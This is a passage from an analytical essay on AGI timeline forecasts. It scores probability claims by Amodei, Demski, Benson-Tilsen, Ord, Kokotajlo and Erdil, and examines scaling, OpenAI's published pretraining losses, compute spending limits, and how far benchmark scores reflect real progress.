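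The writer answered with examples of slower progress. About four decades passed between the invention of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom. AlphaGo's victory in 2016 came 73 years after the first ideas about neural networks. Yann LeCun expected his research plan to take at least a decade, and probably much longer. But the writer didn't claim to know which comparison was best, and said the uncertainty couldn't be reduced.

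That admission is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 0.1%. Someone who can't tell whether seven years or 73 is the better comparison should think the chance that it's seven is far more than one in a thousand. By Lindy's law, there was about a 47% chance of an advance as big as the transformer in the seven years from 2025. The overall chance of AGI could then be below 0.1% only if the chance of such an advance leading to AGI in time were below about 0.2%.

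The writer's 95% confidence causes a similar problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the writer's reasoning is wrong, and that in that case AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within seven years. The overall chance is then

$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.20 \approx 0.011$$

or 1.1%, eleven times the writer's figure. To keep the total at 0.1%, the chance of AGI has to be no more than 2% even if the reasoning is wrong.

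The writer's best defense is that the post defined AGI as AI that learns from as few examples as a person does and is just as reliable, adaptable and creative. AI might do most office jobs without meeting that definition, so a low probability is more reasonable here than it would be for human-level AI in the usual sense. But the writer also said that significant progress where models were weak would be a reason to think AGI was closer. At the time, the best models scored under 30% on ARC-AGI-2. Within about a year, the winning entry in the ARC Prize contest scored 91%, and agents had improved greatly. By the writer's own reasoning, the probability should have gone up.

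### "Almost certainly no later than 2030"

Dario Amodei's 2030 deadline is the best-known confident forecast on the other side. Forethought quotes him as saying, a month before he set it, that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027".

If "almost certainly" means 95%, Amodei's forecast has a better expected score than a 50% forecast, under a logarithmic scoring rule, only if the true chance is above 78%. Kokotajlo's median for a similar standard was 2030, which implies roughly a 50% chance by that date. If Kokotajlo was right, Amodei's expected penalty is about 1.5, compared with 0.7 for a 50% forecast. So someone can think Amodei is overconfident while being no more skeptical than Kokotajlo, one of the most prominent people who expect human-level AI soon.

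Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is another such critic. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he wrote that he expected Anthropic's prediction to have clearly proved false by the middle of 2027. He also expected that by early 2027 AI might double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies, and would usually succeed at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day.

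Amodei didn't attach a number to "almost certainly", so nobody can say exactly how wrong he would be if 2030 passed without such AI. The forum writer's 0.1% was harder to defend, but readers could check what it implied.

### How Demski went from 60% to 30%

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) is a long written debate between the AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. Demski began by giving a 50% or 60% probability that AI would be able to do almost anything better than people by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave around 0.5% to 1%, and asked how anyone could be as sure as Demski was.

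Benson-Tilsen argued that general intelligence probably requires several new ideas about algorithms. Computers wouldn't contain those ideas by accident, and he saw no strong evidence that researchers already had most of them. He thought language models had improved by absorbing what people have written, which didn't show that they could come up with their own ideas. Someone who saw carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight might predict a carriage that could pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but that took new inventions.

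Demski replied that AI companies had already changed methods twice when they needed to, by adding training on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. He argued that they could try another idea if one failed. He also expected AI to speed up research, even without much creativity, by quickly turning researchers' existing ideas into working programs.

Demski expected most of the chance of human-level AI to fall before 2030 because spending on compute can't keep growing at the current rate for much longer. Benson-Tilsen questioned why the probability should be so concentrated, asking why AI should need either one more large increase in compute or decades of work, rather than some amount of new thinking in between. Demski said the probability drops after 2030 mainly because the money runs out. He added that if nothing dramatic had happened by then, that would also be evidence against the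 whole approach.

Near the end, Demski wrote that for his forecast to come true, one or two new training methods would have to be enough to produce AI research assistants capable of major innovations, or scaling alone would have to produce them before the money ran out. Comparable methods had been arriving about once every two years, and he gave scaling alone no more than a 10% chance. He then lowered his probability to about 30%.

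Demski halved his forecast mostly by spelling out its assumptions, without learning any important new fact about AI. This suggests that the original figure was too high for the evidence he had. He had admitted at the start that his median was decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen and only a few years away after talking with Kokotajlo. If his latest conversation can move his forecast that far, the forecast should cover both short and long timelines.

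Benson-Tilsen also looks overconfident in his figure. He argued that people should take a fairly uninformed stance, which he said leads to long timelines. But spreading the probability evenly over a hundred years gives 5% for the next five years, and Laplace's rule gives about 7%. His threshold was higher than human-level AI, which justifies a somewhat lower figure, but a figure of 1% requires evidence that the goal is far away. His main argument was that there is little evidence that it is near.

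In the comments, one reader wanted to reserve "high confidence" for probabilities above 75%. Demski answered that even 1% is high if the evidence supports only 0.001%. Benson-Tilsen said he would disagree with someone who put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 10%, but would struggle to find much to discuss with them. If they put it at 25%, he would expect to find a specific disagreement.

### When a narrow forecast is reasonable

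Good evidence can justify a narrow range. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, and humility would have been a poor reason to widen that forecast, because the company had a well-tested formula and knew exactly what it was predicting. Forecasters of human-level AI have several well-measured trends, but they don't know which point on any of them corresponds to human level.

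They can still say what evidence would make them more confident. The reader who wanted to reserve "high confidence" for probabilities above 75% said that competent AI agents would give them that much confidence in short timelines, and that time horizons beyond 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change their mind. By METR's measure, the best models passed 16 hours in 2026, though METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. After seeing AI complete very large software tasks whose results are easy to check, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they shift when he thinks about them further.

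Ord's argument from disagreement is weaker when some of the people who disagree know more than others. Ajeya Cotra, for example, has said she now defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research. She thinks they understand the main arguments as well as she does and have much more hands-on experience with the best models.

A simple average shows how much depends on this. Suppose a forecaster gives weight w to another person's probability and the rest to their own:

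$$P = w\,P_{\text{other}} + (1-w)\,P_{\text{own}}$$

If Benson-Tilsen starts at 1% and gives Demski's final 30% equal weight, he should move to 15.5%. To stay below 2%, he has to give Demski less than 3.5% of the weight. He might have good reason to, since he had questioned Demski at length and still couldn't see how the evidence led to 30%. Two people who accept that disagreement should move them can still differ on how far, because they may choose different weights or different ways of averaging. With equal weights, taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities gives about 6%.

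Ord's argument also works best when forecasters have reached their views independently, and many haven't. Benson-Tilsen has complained that many people with short timelines can repeat good arguments for them but got their dates from the people around them, so a hundred people who expect AGI by 2030 may represent only a handful of separate judgments. Greenblatt usually states probabilities closer to what he would believe without deferring to anyone, to avoid a cascade in which each person adjusts toward the last. If everyone averaged their forecasts with everyone else's, they would agree without having learned anything about AI.

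A broad forecast can also be a way to avoid being wrong. Nobody now working on AI will live to see the end of Ord's 80% interval, and his milestone is vague. One reader objected that his examples of it, which include mass unemployment and a doubling of technological progress, differ greatly and are each hard to define. Ord accepted this, but replied that a precise definition, such as replacing 99% of remote jobs, leaves people arguing about the hardest 1%, which has little to do with what matters.

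But a broad forecast still implies probabilities for the next few years, and those can be scored. In March 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029, while Ord gave about 10% for almost the same period. Treating their milestones as the same, which they are not quite, the penalties would be:

| | If it arrives by early 2029 | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (28%) | 1.27 | 0.33 |
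| Ord (10%) | 2.30 | 0.11 |

Ord's expected penalty is lower than Kokotajlo's if the true chance was below about 18%, and higher if it was above. So Ord takes a risk by spreading his probability so widely, because his forecast was too broad if the evidence in March pointed to the next few years.

### Acting on a broad forecast

A government that waits to learn when transformative AI will arrive probably won't find out until the change is under way. In a July 2026 interview, Ord told Rob Wiblin that treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual is one of 14 mistakes people make about timelines (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026). He compares a government that does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

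Ord thinks that governments, universities and charities should do more to prepare for early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take longer to have an effect. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving before then. That lowers the expected value of writing one by only about 20%. If someone's best idea for a project would take five to ten years, he guesses that it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for the chance that AI arrives first.

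Greenblatt agreed with much of this in a comment on the essay, including the breadth of the forecast, but he thinks most people should still focus on early arrival. He thinks work aimed at early arrival does more good, because early arrival would be more dangerous and is easier to plan for, since the world would still resemble today's. He also expects this work to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early. At the time he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five.

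Their disagreement is partly about probabilities and partly about how much good early work does. With Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years, a project that helps only in that case is worth as much as one that helps only later if it does four times as much good:

$$0.20 \times 4 = 0.80 \times 1$$

Someone who fully accepts Ord's forecast could therefore still work entirely on early arrival if they thought such work was more than four times as effective. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's 50% would need to think it only slightly more effective.

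### How far apart the camps are

Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, discussed their forecasts on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in late November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that they mainly disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. Patel's summary puts Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance above 50% and Erdil's at around 20%. In the conversation, Erdil said 10% to 20% over the next three years.

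Both men said this was not a huge difference, and comparing odds shows why. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. Dividing one forecaster's odds by the other's shows how strong evidence would have to be to move someone from one forecast to the other.

| Forecasts | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|
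| Kokotajlo (50%) and Erdil (20%) | 4 |
| Demski at the end (30%) and Benson-Tilsen (1%) | 42 |
| Demski at the start (60%) and Benson-Tilsen (1%) | about 150 |
| The forum researcher's acceptable figure (20%) and the writer's 0.1% | about 250 |

To reach 50%, Erdil would need evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. A few months of surprising results might provide that, whereas the forum writer would need extraordinary evidence to reach 20%.

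Their medians make them sound much further apart. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. These are different milestones, and without an intelligence explosion, full automation could come long after the automation of AI research.

For the same reason, the end of 2028 won't show clearly which of them was right. An onlooker who trusts them equally today should favor Erdil's view by about 62% to 38% if there has been no explosion by the end of 2028, and Kokotajlo's by 71% to 29% if there has been one.

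Kokotajlo and Erdil have both moved toward earlier dates. In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of AI as good as top human experts by January 2029, and by November he gave more than a 50% chance of something at least as demanding. Erdil's median estimate was around 2045 in 2025 and has since moved to 2040. He also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam. Besiroglu, his former colleague, had said that a similar feat would change his mind.

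Erdil and Kokotajlo both think society needs a serious plan, but they still disagree about what to do. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, while Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially. Much of their disagreement comes from different views on how far better AI could speed up research without more chips or much new data from the real world. Erdil says the evidence isn't strong enough for high confidence in a runaway process. Kokotajlo agrees that the acceleration is uncertain, but thinks it will probably be large once AI has taken over the research.

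## Whether scaling still pays, and whether it explains the recent gains

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how far AI could improve without more chips or much new data. The answer depends partly on how much recent progress came from larger training runs and whether such runs are still worth their cost.

### Why people predicted a stall

The scaling law itself implies diminishing returns. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining removable loss. After four such increases, a run costs $1 trillion at the same prices, and 24% of the original removable loss is left. The first increase adds $900 million to the cost of a run and removes 30% of the original removable loss, while the fourth adds $900 billion and removes only about 10%.

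Data would run short even sooner. If model size and data grow in proportion, 10,000 times the compute requires 100 times the data. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so 100 times that is 1,500 trillion, or 50 times what a large public copy of the web contained after simple deduplication. The run would also need 10,000 times as much chip time and electricity, unless chips improved.

People who predicted a stall could therefore still believe that the scaling law would hold, because companies could run out of money, text or power even if it did.

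### Late 2024 and GPT-5

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg soon reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and a leading early advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had leveled off. In December he told a machine learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end because the internet supplies only a limited amount of training data.

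OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Outsiders guessed that it took about ten times GPT-4's compute, and smaller reasoning models beat it at math. But the formula predicts only a modest gain from a tenfold increase in compute. The disappointing results showed that the next step in pretraining was expensive for what it delivered, but they didn't show that it delivered nothing.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and many people had expected another leap like GPT-4. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, wrote that o1 and o3 had been the last models to shock people and that most other releases since GPT-4 had been incremental. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored 150, only three points above o3, which had come out four months earlier. Frequent releases partly explain the letdown. Reasoning models had already delivered most of the improvement over GPT-4, so users compared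 GPT-5 with o3.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that he had thought 2025 might bring very fast progress, with 50% time horizons of about eight hours by that summer. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, but he thought o3 might have been a one-time bump. He expected horizons to double every 170 days for the next two years.

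He also thought pretraining was producing smaller gains than it used to, and that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

He based the lower figure for 2029 on a chain of steps. AI would first have to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person a month. He gave that a 25% chance by the start of 2028, since the length of tasks AI can do would have to double every 96 days. Automating research engineering would probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research a further three to 18 months. One reader asked whether he was making too much of a single release, since OpenAI might have wanted a model that was cheap to serve to hundreds of millions of people rather than the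 most impressive one it could build.

### What happened after GPT-5

Progress sped up. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, because a whole range of harder coding problems had suddenly become solvable. Epoch AI recorded these scores for the best models on its index:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
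| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |

That is a gain of 8.6 points in seven months. As a rough rule, five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so this gain implies a doubling about every four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026 on METR's revised estimates, put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or a tenfold increase per year. That estimate is much closer to the 96 days that Greenblatt had considered unlikely than to the 170 he expected.

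In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania disputed METR's finding that abilities were growing exponentially and proposed that progress would level off. Within months, the best models had passed the longest horizons METR's tasks could measure reliably. Greenblatt also later more than reversed his earlier cut.

His suspicion about GPT-5's pretraining, however, was right.

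### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, figures that companies usually keep secret. They appear in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), who calls the loss log-perplexity. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the figures are lower than Chinchilla's and can't be compared with them.

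| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that had disappointed people. Its loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5, released more than a year later. So the expensive training run lowered the loss, but OpenAI's next few models didn't build on it. From GPT-5.3 onward, the loss began to fall quickly.

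*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because steady growth in compute reduces loss by less each year. The fit excludes OpenAI's latest internal model, so the steeper line doesn't depend on it. But 13 points spread over four years can't show exactly when the change happened or how long the new pace will last.

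The loss record is good evidence against the claim that pretraining had reached a permanent limit, but less clear evidence of a new, faster kind of progress. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then succeeded with a model code-named Spud, finished around March 2026. That success let the company apply its accumulated improvements and use computing power it had already bought, in several quick steps. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

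The scaling law gives a rough check on this explanation. Suppose that ten times the effective compute removes 30% of the removable loss on this code, as it does on ordinary text. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor, so the table tries three. With floor E, going from loss L₁ to loss L₂ multiplies effective compute by

$$10^{\,\ln\left(\frac{L_2 - E}{L_1 - E}\right)/\ln 0.7}$$

| Assumed floor | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
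|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 19 times | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 70 times | 40 times |

At Todd's estimate of twelvefold growth a year, effective compute would have grown about 6,000-fold in the three and a half years after GPT-4. None of the three floors comes close to that. OpenAI's pretraining seems to have fallen far behind the trend and then partly caught up. Over the nine months after February 2026, twelvefold annual growth would give a factor of about six, which matches the first row, while the other rows imply faster growth. This calculation isn't conclusive because it uses a rate from different text, but it shows that a sevenfold steeper line is compatible with a company catching up.

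The measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the figures don't correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. If the new method splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and the loss of an equally good model would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. That could hide some real progress after GPT-4. The GPT-4o change wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless the method changed again. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI says the sample of code is small.

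Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wants to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of time. Without that plot, outsiders can see that OpenAI's models got better at predicting code, but not how much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

### Gains that the loss does not capture

Pachocki thinks that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a huge amount of data. But reasoning models make it hard to measure progress by loss alone. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. (Epoch AI's table puts o3 slightly lower, at 147.) Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, the 22-point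 gain corresponds to a horizon about 20 times as long.

The losses also don't show when each ability will appear. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would fall where on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki has seen the models, so his expectation for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 is an informed guess, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

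A capable model can still have a high loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project give an extreme example. A company could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. More importantly, they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough that later training alone could produce a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on than on its best human team working without AI. If so, even a real halt in pretraining might not keep human-level AI far away.

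Epoch AI found that progress on three of four broad measures of ability sped up when reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed recent reinforcement learning at that kind of work. If that is right, the faster progress was partly specific to the kinds of work developers trained models for, and forecasters shouldn't assume that it extends to every office job.

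The faster trend may also have been a one-time change that different companies made at different times, as the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in late 2026. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's stayed on their old trend until late 2025 and then sped up by a similar amount. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both speedups if Anthropic adopted it later than OpenAI. Others think Anthropic's speedup came from AI helping with its research. If nostalgebraist is right, there is less reason to expect another speedup, but also no sign that the current pace is about to fall.

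Whether this progress counts as "scaling-driven" depends on which stage of training a person means. Developers invented a way to train models to reason and then used much more compute on it, so scaling mattered, but only once they had the new method. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 is poor evidence that bigger pretraining runs keep producing bigger gains. It better fits Todd's view that developers turn to another driver of progress when one slows down.

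### How much came from compute and how much from better methods

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in his company's model abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that were ahead of every other company's models at the time. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute have usually been too high.

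That is surprisingly little compute, since 10²⁶ is only 2.5 to 12.5 times Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4. At the fourfold yearly growth Todd reported, training compute should have grown 64-fold in three years. "Most" allows for some larger models, but Anthropic reached the front of the field without following that trend in every training run.

Better methods could have made up the difference. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given ability about sixfold each year. This is higher than earlier estimates, including Todd's threefold, though the researchers consider the estimates broadly consistent. Three years of sixfold gains multiply effective compute by 216, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. The increase in compute from GPT-4 to 10²⁶ operations adds between 0.4 and 1.1 orders of magnitude. On these figures, better methods account for between two-thirds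 and 85% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. These shares are approximate because the comparison mixes two companies' models.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on estimates of compute. If researchers think a recent model used more compute than it did, they underestimate how much of its ability came from better methods rather than from compute. Kaplan's correction therefore suggests that algorithmic progress, at least at Anthropic, may be faster than outsiders thought.

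"Better methods" includes better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Jerry Han tested how much data and model design each contributed. They took a publicly known model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on many combinations of the two, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement barely depended on each other.

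Multiplied together, they make a factor of 44, or about 1.9 a year, far below Ho and colleagues' estimate. One likely reason is that Patel and Han studied only pretraining, using at most 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of GPT-4's compute. They point out that many advances in model design matter most at large sizes, where training can become unstable or run out of memory. Those advances make it possible to use far more compute, a benefit that a small experiment can't detect. But careful selection of data may help small models more than large ones, because a small model has less capacity to spare for low-quality data.

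Nobody can cleanly divide progress between compute and methods. A method that keeps training stable across 100,000 chips doesn't help a company that has only 1,000. Researchers also need compute to find new methods, because they have to run many experiments. A company can therefore need far more chips each year even if its largest training run hardly grows. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

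The figures weaken the simplest version of the case that human-level AI is near. Aschenbrenner assumed that compute and methods would each add about half an order of magnitude a year. The estimates above give a similar total, 2.7 to 3.4 orders of magnitude in three years, but with less from compute and more from methods than he assumed. Outsiders can forecast compute fairly well from companies' orders for chips and buildings. New methods are harder to forecast because nobody can order them in advance, so a forecast that depends mostly on methods should have a wider range.

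They also weaken the prediction that limits on compute will stop progress. If most of the growth in effective compute came from better methods, it could continue for a while after training runs stopped growing, though probably more slowly, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. The Chinese developer Moonshot may soon provide a test. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if new US rules cut off its access to overseas data centers with Nvidia chips. That would be a serious setback, but Moonshot would still be releasing new models.

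### How long the inputs can keep growing

Money will probably limit growth before the end of the decade. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) puts planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, though not all of it is for AI, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. If spending kept growing 80% a year, the four companies would spend about $7.8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of the current US economy. That won't happen unless AI starts producing enormous revenue.

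There were already signs of financial strain. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. By Bloomberg's count, those four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending. An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. But investors were still willing to put money into AI. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported.

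These commitments make a sudden stop before about 2028 unlikely, since companies have already ordered the equipment and leased the buildings, but they don't guarantee that spending will keep growing as fast. In August 2025, Greenblatt expected growth in compute to start slowing in about four years.

Chips are in short supply too. AI now takes about half of the world's memory chip capacity, according to a forecast by the market research firm IDC that Android Authority covered in December 2026. As a result, makers of phones and computers are paying much higher prices. If AI companies bought the other half, they would only double their supply, so growth beyond that has to come from better chips or new factories, which take years to build.

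Electricity supply probably leaves room for much larger training runs. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that companies could probably carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest limits. That is 2,000 times the 10²⁶ that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below. At fourfold growth a year, it would take five and a half years to grow that much. But the estimate assumes that a company would want to devote so much of its equipment to one run, when it also needs equipment for experiments and customers. The estimate also can't account for local politics. The law firm WilmerHale noted that candidates of both parties in the November 2026 midterm elections campaigned on electricity bills that they blamed on data centers.

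Data may be the most uncertain limit. Patel and Han say leading models train on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data for their size, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At that extreme, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 200 trillion tokens, several times what the public web contains without duplicates. Repeating good text dozens of times works worse than adding new text of lower quality. Developers can also train on text written by AI, but Patel and Han did not test how well that works. If it works poorly, they think pretraining will lose its main source of progress.

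OpenAI's falling loss suggests the company had not run out of useful data by late 2026. But OpenAI measured the loss on code, and a developer can produce almost unlimited new code and check automatically whether it works. The falling loss is much weaker evidence about the supply of good legal analysis or history.

Slower spending growth would matter most if it also slowed the search for better methods. Suppose a dollar buys a third more compute each year, and methods improve sixfold a year while spending grows 80%. The table shows what would happen if spending growth then fell to 20%. In the last row, improvement in methods slows as much as compute growth does, measured in orders of magnitude.

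| | Compute bought | Methods | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 80% a year | 2.4 times a year | 6 times a year | 14 times a year |
| Spending grows 20%, methods unaffected | 1.6 | 6 | 10 |
| Spending grows 20%, methods slow equally | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4 |

Effective compute takes about ten months to grow tenfold in the first row, a year in the second, and about 19 months in the third. If spending levels off around 2029, this growth could therefore slow barely noticeably or to about half its pace, depending on how much compute researchers need to make discoveries.

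## Whether test scores measure progress toward human-level ability

Growth in effective compute matters only for what it lets models do, and most of the evidence about that comes from tests. Scores rose steeply in 2026, including on ARC-AGI-3. How much these gains show about progress toward doing people's jobs depends on whether the models had practiced on similar questions, how the test makers mark the answers, and how closely the tasks resemble real work.

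### Leaked questions

Benchmark questions often end up on the internet, and developers train models on internet text, so a model may remember an answer instead of working it out. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote about a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school math problems, and gave models both sets. Some families of models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, which suggests that these models had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

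METR keeps about 85% of its time-horizon tasks private. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizons in March without the public tasks, the 50% horizons were mostly similar, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. The model had done very well on a public set of machine learning research tasks, and METR thinks those scores are legitimate. Even if they weren't, removing them would set Opus 4.6 back about three months, because a 40% cut is about three-quarters of a doubling and horizons were doubling roughly every four months. That difference matters when comparing two models released in the same season, but it has little effect on a trend that runs from two seconds to many hours.

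Developers can also train models on similar tasks without seeing the real ones. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from 2025, points out that METR publishes the topic of each task, and that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most that year. A developer who trained a model heavily on those topics, perhaps for good commercial reasons, would raise its horizon. The model would be better at those tasks, but its score would be a worse guide to how well it does work it wasn't trained for.

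### Tasks that are easy to mark

Benchmark makers have to mark thousands of answers cheaply, so most benchmarks ask for a number, a choice among options, or a program that passes automatic tests. METR warns that benchmarks may cover only a narrow range of the work people care about. Reinforcement learning also favors easily marked work, so a rising average score probably overstates progress on other work.

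METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI agent tested on a few real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Automatic tests usually miss problems that can lead a reviewer to reject working code, such as missing documentation, a disregard for the project's conventions, or code that would be hard for the next person to change. A forecaster who looked only at the automatic tests in 2025 would have thought the agent nearly ready to do the job. Agents have improved greatly since then, but a forecaster could make the same mistake about a newer agent and a harder job.

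### Why smooth progress can look sudden

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper lists dozens of examples. On three-digit addition, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. If abilities appear without warning, the next training run might produce almost any ability, and a forecast of human-level AI could be little more than a guess.

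Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. The arithmetic is the same as in Todd's example of the 20-step agent. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting ten in a row right is

$$P = p^{10}$$

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
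|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

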